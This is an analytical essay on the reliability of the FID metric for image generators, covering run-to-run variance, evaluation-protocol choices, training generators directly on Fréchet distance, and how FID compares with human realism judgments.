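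Compression can lower FID too. The LSUN church photographs are JPEG files of quality 75, and StyleGAN2 reproduces only some of their compression artifacts. Saving its churches as JPEGs of quality 87 instead of losslessly lowered their FID from 4.00 to 3.48. FID correctly measured that the compressed churches were statistically closer to the compressed photographs, but this 13% improvement came from changing the file format and doesn't mean the generator draws churches any better.

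### Retraining the same generator

Two runs of the same training recipe give different FIDs even when the evaluator processes every image identically. Dufour and colleagues measured this on SiT, a diffusion-type transformer, using ImageNet at 256×256. In their main experiment, they trained 25 networks that differed only in their random seeds and drew ten samples of 50,000 images from each. The resulting 250 FIDs averaged 34.74 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.137 across samples from the same network and 0.438 across the 25 network averages, which is 3.2 times as large.

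Training uses randomness in three places: the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the noise that the method adds at every step. The standard deviation of FID was 0.336 when only the noise varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.221 when only the image order varied. With all three fixed, rounding differences between graphics processors still changed the final weights by 5–6%, but FID varied by only 0.047. No set of initial weights was consistently best. When the researchers combined ten sets with 15 choices of image order and noise, the set with the best average FID came first in only 5 of the 15.

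Larger networks and longer training lowered FID but barely changed its relative spread between training runs. Over 76 combinations of model size and training length, the standard deviation between runs was 0.74% to 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.3%. For the largest model, the luckiest run had the same FID after one million steps as the unluckiest had after two million. A researcher who compared those two runs could report a twofold training speedup that was due to chance.

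The paper's threshold for a meaningful gap is 1.3% in its abstract and 2% in its advice to practitioners, and according to a third passage, gains below 3–4% need confirmation from several training runs. The 3–4% figure is the best guide when each method has only one run. If each FID has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two FIDs has a standard deviation of $1.3\times\sqrt2$, or 1.8%, so 95% of the gaps between equally good methods will fall within about 3.6%. For generators with an FID near 15, 3.6% is 0.54, but the paper reports that published methods routinely differ by 0.1.

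A single training run with an FID of 15 has a 95% margin of ±0.38. Averaging several runs divides this margin by the square root of the number of runs. The paper recommends 25 runs to bring the margin below 0.1, though its formula gives 15. Few laboratories have the computing power for either. The whole study used about 100,000 H100 GPU hours.

The percentages come from one family of generators trained with one method on one dataset, so they may not apply elsewhere. The problem persisted in a different feature space, DINOv2, where retraining changed the Fréchet distance 4.8 times as much as resampling did, with a standard deviation of 0.86% between runs.

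### Choices that an honest author has to make

Requesting exactly 50 images of each class gives lower FIDs than using random labels, as *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* found. *AlphaFlow* (2025) found reductions of up to 10%, while distances in DINOv2 and CLIP features barely changed, and reported FIDs for equal classes and random labels separately. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) puts the advantage at about 0.1. It uses equal-class scores for its own model and for other models whose papers provide them. Many papers don't specify which labels they used, and for those it copies the published FID, so some of those models may be at a disadvantage of about 0.1.

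*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* attributes the 0.1 difference to random labels, which give some classes more than 50 images and others fewer, adding error to the estimated covariance. For LlamaGen, this raises $K$ from 28,652 to 34,131, which adds 0.110 to FID at 50,000 images. At 10,000 images, the theory predicted a difference of 0.438, and the measured difference was 0.458. On a dataset with 100 classes, the effect at 50,000 images is about 0.03.

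Generating the same number of images for each class reduces noise, and there is a good case for making it the standard. The choice also matters more as generators improve. A reduction of 0.11 is about 2% of LlamaGen's FID, but nearly 9% of an FID of 1.28. The distances in DINOv2 and CLIP features may hardly change because current generators are still far from real images in those spaces, so label noise would be a small part of the total.

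Guidance strength has a much larger effect. Dufour and colleagues searched for the strength that gave the lowest FID for each of the 250 combinations of network and sampling seed, using about 14 FID evaluations per combination. The average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4. Unlike a change of labels, guidance changes the images and makes them easier to recognize, so some of this gain is probably genuine. But the scores of two identical networks could differ by 27 points if only one had its guidance tuned.

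Tuning the guidance strength roughly halved the relative spread in FID between training runs, to 0.67%, but it also reordered them, moving eight of the 25 networks by at least five places. An error of 0.05 in the strength shifted FID about as much as drawing a new sample did, so a single FID with guidance means little unless the paper also reports how its authors chose the strength.

The same study shows that choosing a setting by one version of FID can make another version worse. Across ten learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), FID without guidance was best at the highest rate for all four model sizes. At that rate, three of ten runs of the smallest model and one of ten runs of the largest failed altogether. FID with tuned guidance was best at a lower, safer rate. For the two middle sizes, choosing the rate by FID without guidance made FID with tuned guidance 7.7%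 to 11.5% worse.

Authors also have to choose a checkpoint, one of the versions of the network saved during training. When Parmar and colleagues scored the checkpoints of a model that turns pictures of horses into zebras, which one scored best depended on the resizing method. Sampling noise also affects the choice. If 20 late checkpoints were equally good and each score varied by 0.4%, as it did for SiT, the lowest score would be about 0.7% below the average by chance. Early scores are a poor guide to later ones. The rankings of SiT's training runs after 200,000 steps and after two million had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61.

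A paper can fully disclose how it measured FID in a few sentences. *Improved Training of Strong Stochastic Flow Maps* (2026) states that every model used the same 50,000 sampling seeds, with 50 images per class. It also names the FID software and gives the strength of its baseline's guidance and the part of sampling where it applied. Readers can use these details to tell whether another method's FID is comparable. However, sharing sampling seeds doesn't show how much of a method's score is due to a lucky training run.

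### How does noise become gaming?

Noise is the variation between repeats of the same procedure, and averaging over enough repeats removes it. A difference in protocol, such as a different resizing method, shifts FID in much the same way each time, so removing its effect requires scoring all the generators by one protocol rather than averaging. Either becomes gaming when it favours one side of a comparison and the paper presents the resulting gap as better image generation.

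Suppose two laboratories use the same SiT recipe. The first trains one network, with an expected FID of 34.74. The second trains 25 and publishes the best, which averaged 33.75 in Dufour and colleagues' experiment, or 2.8% less. If the second laboratory also keeps only the most favourable sample, it can report 33.59, the lowest of the experiment's 250 scores. Its method would then appear 3.3% better than the first laboratory's, even though the methods are identical and each score is measured correctly.

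A reader who draws new images from the network that averaged 33.75 will get about 33.75 again, because that network has a lower FID than most others trained with the same recipe. Any further gain from a favourable sample of images will disappear. A reader who trains a new network with the recipe should expect an FID of 34.74, so the whole advantage will be lost. The second laboratory can therefore claim that it has a network with an FID of 33.75, but not that its recipe is better.

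When FIDs are low, the evaluation protocol can affect the score more than luck in training. Suppose two laboratories use the same recipe with tuned guidance, and the first reports an FID of 1.50 with random class labels. The second keeps the best of ten training runs, which lowers its score by about 1%, or 0.015, if the relative spread between runs matches SiT's. It also generates equal numbers of images per class, a one-line change in the evaluation code. If random labels affect the score as they do for LlamaGen, this lowers it by a further 0.11. The second laboratory would report about 1.375, with most of its lead due to the change in class labels.

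Researchers can remove the effect of lucky sampling with little extra computation by choosing the checkpoint and guidance strength on one set of generated images and reporting FID on a new set. To remove the effect of lucky training runs, they need to train each method several times, with the same number of runs for each. Neither precaution detects copying from the training set or saving church images at the JPEG quality that gives the lowest FID, because these practices lower FID on every new set of images.

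## What happens when FID becomes the training objective?

A lucky training run lowers FID by about 3%, but training a generator on FID itself can lower it by three quarters. For years, such training was impractical because a reliable FID needs so many images.

### Why is a training batch too small?

A covariance matrix estimated from 1,024 images has zero variance in at least 1,025 of the 2,048 feature directions, however varied the generator is, because 1,024 points can't spread out in more than 1,023 directions. FID's sampling bias is also far larger than in an evaluation. For a generator with LlamaGen's $K$ of 28,652, the bias would be about 28 points at 1,024 images, if the $1/N$ rule held for such small samples. Training on an FID computed from so few images could lower it by changing how widely the features spread, without bringing the images closer to the real data.

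Mathiasen and Hvilshøj used FID as a training objective with only 128 generated images per step, and found a way to calculate it quickly. The covariance of the generated features is $CC^T$, where $C$ has 2,048 rows and 128 columns. Calculating FID requires the square roots of the eigenvalues of $CC^T\Sigma_r$, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. But $C^T\Sigma_rC$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues and is only 128 by 128. Using the smaller matrix cut the FID calculation from 12.15 seconds per training step to 0.23, which saves almost two weeks over 100,000 steps.

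They added FID to the usual loss of three GANs, kept the discriminators, and computed the final scores against validation images. FID fell from 21.81 to 11.48 for SNGAN on CIFAR-10, from 15.67 to 11.03 for DCGAN on CelebA, and from 129.48 to 97.64 for SAGAN on ImageNet. When they removed the discriminator from SNGAN after 1,000 steps, the generator started producing unrealistic artifacts. Glow, which has no discriminator, also produced unrealistic artifacts when they trained it on FID together with its likelihood. They suggest that a discriminator learns to detect such artifacts and penalizes them.

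To see what FID alone does to images, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took a pretrained BigGAN, discarded its discriminator and continued training on FID. A headless dog gained a head, and a bird without a beak gained something like one, but some dogs gained two heads. They suggest, plausibly, that if generated images activate a "head" pattern less than real ones do, adding heads brings the averages closer, regardless of how the heads are distributed among the dogs.

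Earlier work on GANs concluded that 128 images are enough for training, but *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* found otherwise for a stronger generator. Its main test case is pMF-B, the smallest of the pixel MeanFlow generators, which turn noise into pixels in one pass through the network. Training pMF-B on the Fréchet distance of each batch of 1,024 images worsened FID from 3.31 to 3.84. The two results may both be right. The GANs started much further from the real data and had a discriminator to correct them, so even a rough estimate could help. At an FID of 3.31, the error in a batch estimate is probably larger than the difference it is meant to measure.

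### How does FD-loss work?

The paper's method, FD-loss, uses a large population of images to estimate the distance but computes gradients for only the latest batch. It is a form of post-training, which means further training of a finished generator with a new objective. The version that the paper uses by default works as follows:

1. Compute the mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ of the real images' features once, in advance. The training needs no other information about real images.
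2. Generate 50,000 images with the unmodified generator. Use their features to initialize a running mean $\mu_g$ and a running second moment $M_g$, which is the average of $ff^T$ over the feature vectors $f$.
3. At each step, generate 1,024 new images, compute their features and mix their averages into the running ones:

$$\mu_g\leftarrow\beta\mu_g+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M_g\leftarrow\beta M_g+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \beta=0.999.$$

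4. Recover the covariance as $\Sigma_g=M_g-\mu_g\mu_g^T$ and put it into the Fréchet distance formula.
5. Compute the gradient through the new images only, treating the older averages as constants, and update the generator's weights.

One feature is enough to show what this gradient does. Its derivative with respect to the feature value $f$ of one new image is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial f}=2w\,\big(f-T(f)\big),\qquad T(f)=\mu_r+\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_g}(f-\mu_g),$$

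where $w$ is the image's small weight in the running average. Each image therefore has a target value, $T(f)$, and the gradient pulls it there. Suppose the real images have mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the generated ones have 0.8 and 0.3. An image at 0.8 has a target of 1.0, and one at 1.1 has a target of 1.5. An image at 0.5 is already at its target, and one at 0.2 has a target of 0. The pulls shift the whole set upward and spread it out.

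The targets don't come from particular real photographs, and the gradient doesn't constrain how an image reaches its target. Training moves the generator's weights in whichever direction lowers the distance fastest. If a feature responds to dog heads, the generator can raise it by drawing a better head, drawing a second head, or adding some texture that the network happens to respond to.

FD-loss also divides the distance by its own current value:

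$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\mathrm{FD}}{\mathrm{sg}(\mathrm{FD})+0.01}.$$

The function sg, for "stop gradient", makes the program treat the denominator as a constant. This makes it possible to combine feature spaces with very different scales, since lowering any of the distances by 1% counts about equally. The pressure to lower FID also hardly eases as the score improves, because a 10% reduction counts as much at 0.8 as at 3.3.

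The paper also tested computing the distance from a queue that stores the features of the most recent images. With 50,000 images in the queue, pMF-B reached an FID of 0.89, compared with 1.22 for 500,000. The paper attributes this to stale features, left over from earlier versions of the generator. Staleness can't be the whole explanation, because images in the longer queue are about 240 steps old on average, while the running average with $\beta=0.999$ has an average age of about 1,000 steps and gave the best FID, 0.81. The longer queue may do worse than the running average because it keeps each image at full weight until the image drops out, whereas the running average gradually reduces its weight.

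### How is FDr^6 defined?

A generator trained on FID needs some other measure, and the same paper introduced FDr^6 for this purpose. For a feature network $\phi$, let $\mathcal{G}$ be the generated images, $\mathcal{T}$ the ImageNet training set and $\mathcal{V}$ the 50,000 validation photographs. Then

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi(\mathcal{G})=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\mathcal{G},\mathcal{T})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\mathcal{V},\mathcal{T})},\qquad \mathrm{FDr}^6(\mathcal{G})=\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}(\mathcal{G}).$$

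The six networks are Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. The division is necessary because the validation photographs' own distances range from 0.04 in MAE features to 56.87 in ConvNeXt features.

The paper overstates the meaning of a ratio of 2 when it describes the images as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set as validation photographs are. The Fréchet distance in the formula is squared, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to about 1.4 times the distance, and nobody has calibrated any of the six spaces to perception.

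Networks with larger ratios also contribute more to the average. Before post-training, pMF-B has ratios of 31.03 in SigLIP2 features and 23.30 in CLIP features, which together contribute two thirds of its FDr^6 of 13.70. Its Inception ratio is 1.98, and reducing that alone to zero would lower FDr^6 by only 0.33. A large improvement in FDr^6 must therefore come mostly from the other networks, so FDr^6 is a useful check on training with Inception.

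### What did training on FID improve?

After 50 passes of 1,250 steps each, training on Inception features alone lowered pMF-B's FID from 3.31 to 0.81 and its FDr^6 from 13.70 to 10.81. The next table gives results after 100 passes for three families of generators at three sizes. iMF works in a compressed latent space and, like pMF, needs one run of the network per image. JiT is a diffusion-type generator that normally needs many runs. "Three spaces" means SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features together.

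| Generator | FID before | FDr^6 before | FID, Inception only | FDr^6, Inception only | FID, three spaces | FDr^6, three spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 13.70 | 0.77 | 10.66 | 0.85 | 3.50 |
| pMF-L | 2.72 | 9.09 | 0.73 | 6.19 | 0.78 | 2.09 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 6.87 | 0.72 | 4.86 | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| iMF-B | 3.45 | 15.29 | 0.79 | 11.34 | 0.88 | 5.56 |
| iMF-L | 1.93 | 9.06 | 0.75 | 6.63 | 0.79 | 2.74 |
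| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 8.39 | 0.72 | 6.01 | 0.76 | 2.45 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 15.65 | 0.76 | 22.48 | 1.00 | 5.53 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 10.73 | 0.73 | 12.75 | 0.77 | 3.24 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 7.66 | 0.72 | 10.18 | 0.75 | 2.65 |

For the six pMF and iMF generators, Inception-only training lowered FID by 60% to 77% and FDr^6 by 22% to 32%. The second improvement is smaller but too large to dismiss. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reweighted a face generator's samples, FID fell by 66% but the distance in CLIP features fell by only 4%. For pMF-B after 50 passes, the distance fell by 76% in Inception features, 38% in MAE, 35% in ConvNeXt, 26% in DINOv2, 16% in SigLIP2 and 10% in CLIP. Unlike reweighting, post-training changes the images themselves, and some of the changes evidently brought them closer to photographs in feature spaces that the loss never used.

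Part of the gain came from greater variety. The original pMF-B generator made images that were typical but too much alike, and training on FID corrected this. After 100 passes, its recall had risen from 0.52 to 0.67 and its precision had fallen from 0.81 to 0.76, close to the 0.66 and 0.75 of real validation photographs.

Three generators share the lowest FID in the table, 0.72, which is far below the 1.68 of real validation photographs. FID may not be able to fall much further, because even a perfect generator would score close to 0.6 with a sampling bias like LlamaGen's. The nine Inception-trained generators all score between 0.72 and 0.79. At this level, FID can no longer distinguish them, even though they differ greatly in other feature spaces, with FDr^6 scores from 4.86 to 22.48.

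FD-loss also works on text-to-image generators. The paper applied the three-space version to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model with 2.5 billion parameters, and cut its sampling from 56 network runs to one. The results tended toward photorealism when the reference set was 3 million web photographs, and toward an illustrated look when it was 60,000 stylized images made by GPT-4o. The evidence is a selection of sample images, but it fits the formula. The loss rewards resemblance to whatever reference images the researcher supplies, so it favors realism only if those images are realistic.

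### Does training in one feature space help in the others?

In the paper, pMF-B was trained for 50 passes in each of five feature spaces and in two combinations of spaces, and every resulting model was then measured in six feature spaces. Each network's column gives the ratio of the model's score to that of real validation images.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FID | FDr^6 |
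|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.42 | 6.63 |
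| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.53 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 8.66 | 6.83 | 13.75 | 0.89 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 0.94 | 4.20 |

In each of the five spaces, the generator trained on that space alone has the lowest distance, so a generator's score in its own training space is a poor basis for comparing it with other generators. FDr^6 has a milder form of this problem because the training space is one of the six it averages. Training on SigLIP2 lowered FDr^6 from 13.70 to 5.85, but 58% of the drop came from the SigLIP2 ratio. The average of the other five ratios fell by 38%, from 10.23 to 6.30. Training on Inception alone lowered the average of the five non-Inception ratios by 20%.

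CLIP is the cleanest check because none of the seven runs used it for training. SigLIP2 might have an advantage on the CLIP distance because both networks learned from images with text. MAE learned only by filling in hidden parts of images, so it lacks that advantage, yet training on it cut the CLIP distance by 43%, compared with 10% for training on Inception.

Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 worsened FID by up to 133% but improved FDr^6 more than training on Inception did. The paper describes the objects in these three generators' samples as better structured than those from the Inception-trained generator, and concludes that FID can misrank quality.

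The higher FID of these generators could reflect a loss that Inception detects and the other networks miss. Their Inception Scores rose from 254.6 to between 344 and 399, far above the 232.2 of real photographs, which would be consistent with images that are too typical of their class. The paper doesn't give recall for these runs, so this can't be ruled out. But the last two rows of the table weaken this defense of FID, because adding Inception to SigLIP2 lowered FID from 7.71 to 0.89 and left FDr^6 almost unchanged. Whatever had raised FID was apparently easy to correct without giving up most of the other gains.

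### Why did JiT get worse on FDr^6?

JiT-B's FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76 under Inception-only training, but its FDr^6 rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The two larger JiT generators also improved on FID and got worse on FDr^6.

The numbers before and after training come from different ways of generating images. The original JiT generators made each image in 50 steps, with up to 200 runs of the network including guidance. For post-training, the researchers gave the network pure noise, ran it once and treated its guess at the clean image as the finished picture. Used this way, JiT-L started with an FID of 291.59 and an FDr^6 of 214.75. Inception-only training for 50 passes reduced those to 0.77 and 12.86. The generator therefore improved greatly on both measures from its one-step starting point, and its FDr^6 was worse only in comparison with the original 50-step version.

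With the same network and the same single step, the three-space loss brought JiT-B to an FDr^6 of 5.53, about a third of the 50-step version's. The generator could therefore run up to 200 times faster without the loss of quality that came from training on Inception features alone.

The Inception-trained JiT-H was worse than the 50-step original in three feature spaces. Its distance rose from 5.65 to 13.21 in MAE features, from 11.91 to 20.70 in SigLIP2 features and from 4.28 to 5.39 in DINOv2 features. It fell from 2.52 to 1.92 in ConvNeXt features and slightly in CLIP features. The paper comments that Inception may not be strong enough for this more demanding task and that the generators may show certain artifacts. This makes sense because JiT in one step draws nothing sensible, so the loss has to supply all the structure, whereas pMF-B already draws recognizable objects, and most small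 changes that lower its FID keep them intact.

### How far can FID and image quality separate?

The researchers also tried to break the metrics on purpose. After finding that a queue works for Inception Score (IS) too, they trained pMF-B to optimize Inception-based scores at 100 times the normal learning rate. The resulting generator had an IS of 660 and an FID of 2.09, but its images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and its FDr^6 was 50.66. An IS of 660 means that Inception's predictions have an average entropy of at most 0.6 bits per image, compared with at most 2.1 bits for real photographs, whose IS is 232.2. Salimans and colleagues predicted in 2016 that optimizing IS directly would produce adversarial examples, and this generator's images come close to that.

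A table that listed only FID would rank the spoiled generator slightly ahead of SiT-XL/2, an ordinary, well-regarded generator with an FID of 2.12 and an FDr^6 of 8.44 in the same evaluation. Its IS should arouse suspicion, though, because it is nearly three times that of real photographs. The paper mentions similar failures in early experiments, with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and IS between 500 and 900. Since the stress test used both an unusual objective and an extreme learning rate, it doesn't show which of the two damaged the generator. It also provides little evidence about careful FID training, which left IS close to 300.

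*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two demonstrations that involve only Inception features. The paper calls it Fréchet hacking when the optimized distance keeps improving while image quality, or the distance in other feature spaces, stalls or gets worse.

In the first demonstration, they froze pMF-B and optimized a single noise pattern, applied to all its images, only to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the pattern left visible high-frequency artifacts. This showed that altering a generator's images can improve their FID, which the pixel attacks of Alfarra and colleagues hadn't shown. It is also a very clean test, because the generator stays the same and one fixed pattern can't improve how any object is drawn.

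It's less clear why the noise improves FID. Perhaps pMF-B's images are smoother than photographs, and the pattern adds fine texture that shifts the average features toward the real ones. In that case FID would be measuring a real flaw but improving in response to a bad fix, much as it did when generated churches were JPEG-compressed. Gao and colleagues don't test this explanation. They rely on visible artifacts in their samples, without viewer ratings, as evidence that the images got worse.

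The second demonstration follows JiT-B through Inception-only training. Between training steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%, so the generator moved closer to the real data in Inception's feature space but further from it in CLIP's. Both checkpoints come from the same run and generate images in one step, so the result can't be due to a change in the number of generation steps, which complicates the other JiT comparison.

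This evidence covers one run and one held-out network, and the pattern doesn't appear everywhere. JiT-L had an FDr^6 of 12.86 after 50 passes and 12.75 in a separate run of 100. pMF-B went from 10.81 to 10.66. By this measure, neither generator got worse with longer training, but both improved very little.

### Did people prefer the trained generators?

The paper on FD-loss supports its scores with a human preference study of 2,929 valid votes from 17 people. In each trial, a voter saw two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or called a tie. Some trials compared a post-trained generator with its original version, using the same starting noise for both to make the grids directly comparable. Others compared generators with real photographs.

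The paper counts each tie as half a vote for each side, so a generator that won 50% of its trials, tied 20% and lost 30% would have a preference score of 60%. By this measure, voters preferred the post-trained version to the original in all three families. The trained JiT generator's win is impressive because the original ran the network many times for each image.

However, all the post-trained generators in the study had learned from three feature spaces, so the votes support that version of the method, which brought FDr^6 down to between 1.89 and 5.56 in the table of nine generators. The study didn't include generators trained on Inception alone, so we can't tell from the votes whether the JiT-B with an FID of 0.76 looks better or worse than its 50-step original. The researchers say that pMF-B looks better after Inception training, but this is their own impression. They add that, despite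 its FID of 0.81, it doesn't necessarily look better than other generators with FIDs of 1.0 to 1.5.

The study also has ordinary limits. If the votes were evenly divided among its six pairings, each pairing received about 490, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because each person cast about 170 votes, all affected by that person's tastes. Voters were asked about fidelity, so a generator could win with images that were convincing but too similar to one another. Running the same test on Inception-only generators saved at several points during training would show whether people start to prefer the earlier images at about the time the CLIP distance begins to rise.

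### When did direct optimization stop helping?

Training on FID worked best for generators that already made good images in one step, with a small learning rate and a starting FID well above the level set by sampling bias. Under these conditions, the early drop in FID came with more varied images and smaller distances in every other feature space. Training on FID helped much less, or not at all, when the generator had to learn image structure from Inception features alone, or when training continued after metrics based on other networks had stopped improving.

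Gao and colleagues report that the three-space loss also has a limit. When they trained JiT-B for longer than the usual 125,000 steps, its FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71 and its FDr^6 from 5.53 to 7.70. They present this as evidence that optimizing longer against the same fixed networks doesn't help, and contrast it with their own method, which adds a feature network that keeps learning during training. But the result isn't Fréchet hacking as they define it, because the optimized distances got worse. It looks more like unstable training, since the mean ratio in the three training spaces, calculated from their averages, rose from 2.61 to 6.77, while the mean in the other three rose by only 2%.

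Later work has also found better ways to use the same feature networks. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) replaced the Fréchet distance with a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This gave an FDr^6 of 1.45 for pMF-H, compared with 1.89 for FD-loss, and 1.64 for JiT-H, compared with 2.65. Three of the six networks in FDr^6 also supplied the training features, so the paper's argument that its gains don't depend on optimizing the evaluation metric is only partly true of FDr^6. However, the method also beat FD-loss on the three networks that weren't used in training.

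*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) applied the three-space FD-loss to its own one-step generators for 20 passes and found that the results depended substantially on how it had pretrained them. *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (2026) uses FD-loss as a baseline, but its FID and FDr^6 values match the original paper's to two decimal places. They appear to be copied from that paper, so they do not independently confirm its results.

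In the pMF family, training on FID improved FDr^6 much less per point of FID than using a larger model did. Before post-training, pMF-L's FID was 0.59 lower than the smaller pMF-B's and its FDr^6 was 4.61 lower, a difference of 7.8 points of FDr^6 for each point of FID. Inception-only post-training lowered pMF-B's FID by 2.54 and its FDr^6 by 3.04, or 1.2 points for each point of FID. The post-trained pMF-B had a much better FID than pMF-L without post-training, 0.77 against 2.72, but a worse FDr^6, 10.66 against 9.09. No one has yet asked people which of these two models makes better images.

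## Do better scores mean images that people find more realistic?

To check FID against human judgment, researchers can ask many people whether generated images look real, then see whether generators with lower FIDs fool people more often. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues did this in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, on a larger scale than any earlier study they knew of. They tested 41 generators: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, nine on FFHQ faces and eight on LSUN's bedroom pictures. They collected over 207,000 answers from 1,036 paid participants and compared the results with 17 automatic metrics.

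Stein and colleagues had at least 25 people judge each generator. Each participant practised on 40 images and then saw 200 more, one at a time, with no time limit. Half were training photographs and half came from the generator, and the participant had to say which were real. Salimans and colleagues had found that feedback drastically changed such judgments. Stein and colleagues gave feedback after every answer because they wanted people to judge as accurately as they could. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers. A perfect generator would score 50%, because someone who can't tell its images from real photographs will be wrong half the time.

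| Dataset | Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | LDM | diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ImageNet | BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| ImageNet | ADM | diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| LSUN Bedroom | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| LSUN Bedroom | ADM | diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
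| LSUN Bedroom | Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
| LSUN Bedroom | DDPM | diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% |

People mistook ADM's ImageNet images for real ones far more often than StyleGAN-XL's, although ADM's FID was four times as high. People's error rates were significantly higher for diffusion models than for GANs on every dataset except faces, where the study included only one diffusion model. The paper concludes that FID is unfair to diffusion models.

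How closely FID matches human judgment depends on the dataset. If we rank the generators by FID and by human error rate, using the paper's numbers, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on faces, but −0.15 on ImageNet and −0.17 on bedrooms. A value of 1 would mean that lower FID always went with more convincing images. On ImageNet and bedrooms, a generator's FID was almost no help in predicting how often it fooled people.

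Some of the apparent bias against diffusion models, however, may be a bias in favor of GANs that learned from an ImageNet classifier. DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, had the lowest FID on ImageNet. On bedrooms, two of the three GANs used Projected GAN's method of training against pretrained ImageNet features. The third, an ordinary StyleGAN, had a worse FID than either (2.65), but people misjudged more of the images in its test (21.7%). Leaving out the two projected GANs raises the bedroom correlation from −0.17 to 0.54, although six generators are too few for a firm conclusion. On faces, Projected GAN and another GAN, InsGen, both had an FID of 3.46, but people misjudged 12.0% of the images in Projected GAN's test and 25.5% in InsGen's.

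### Could variety explain the disagreement?

People who see one image at a time can't judge variety, which FID is supposed to measure, so we should expect some disagreement between the two. Stein and colleagues deliberately created an example by running DiT-XL/2 with much stronger guidance, which makes images more typical of their class. This version had the highest human error rate on ImageNet, 33.0%, and the worst FID, 17.24. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. In DINOv2 features, the average ImageNet class scored 15.93 for real photographs, 14.17 for the ordinary DiT and 5.61 for the strongly guided one. This loss of variety, which viewers couldn't see, justifies a worse FID.

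Variety explains the other disagreements less well. GigaGAN's images were less varied within each class and fooled people less often than those of most diffusion models. Yet its FID of 4.16 was better than every diffusion model's except the ordinary DiT's. The researchers also checked whether people mistake unusual photographs for fakes, which would count against varied generators, and found no such tendency on ImageNet or faces.

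### What changed with DINOv2 features?

Stein and colleagues then computed the Fréchet distance in other feature spaces. With DINOv2 features, the distance correlated strongly with human error rate, and GANs lost their advantage over diffusion models. A large CLIP model and MAE also did much better than Inception, whereas SwAV did relatively poorly. Replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance hardly changed the rankings, so the problem was Inception's features rather than the distance formula.

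DINOv2 distance is biased too, and the paper acknowledges that it emphasizes realism more than variety. It correctly ranked the strongly guided DiT below the ordinary one, but still gave the guided model a very good score despite its repetitive images.

When nine networks are all compared with the same human ratings, part of the winner's lead may also be due to chance. New ratings would be the best test. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found correlations of at least 0.7 between DINOv2 distance and human error rate on two datasets, but it used Stein and colleagues' ratings, so it confirms the calculation without adding independent evidence. Other researchers have adopted the metric because of the original result. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), for example, reports it next to FID.

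*HYPE* (2019), whose experiment was the template for Stein and colleagues', also found that FID can fail to match human judgment. The rank correlation between the two was −0.029, effectively zero, though it came from a small set of generators. There is less agreement that DINOv2 solves the problem. In a user study by Veeramacheneni and colleagues that included celebrity faces, their own wavelet distance matched people's preferences better than FID or DINOv2 distance.

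### Faces from a single GAN

Comparing versions of one generator removes the differences between architectures. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) trained a face generator called CGS-GAN and saved 24 versions as its FID fell from 20.84 to 4.68. They mixed 30 faces from each version, 720 in all, with 720 photographs. Twenty people saw every image for 350 milliseconds and judged whether it was real or fake.

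The lower the FID, the more faces people accepted as real. In the study's statistical model, each additional point of FID cut the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%. That figure is hard to interpret because the model also included the photographs and gave them an FID of zero. But the ratings of the generated faces alone show the same general trend. Participants also took longer to reject faces from the better versions, which suggests they were less sure of those answers. They often disagreed with one another, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

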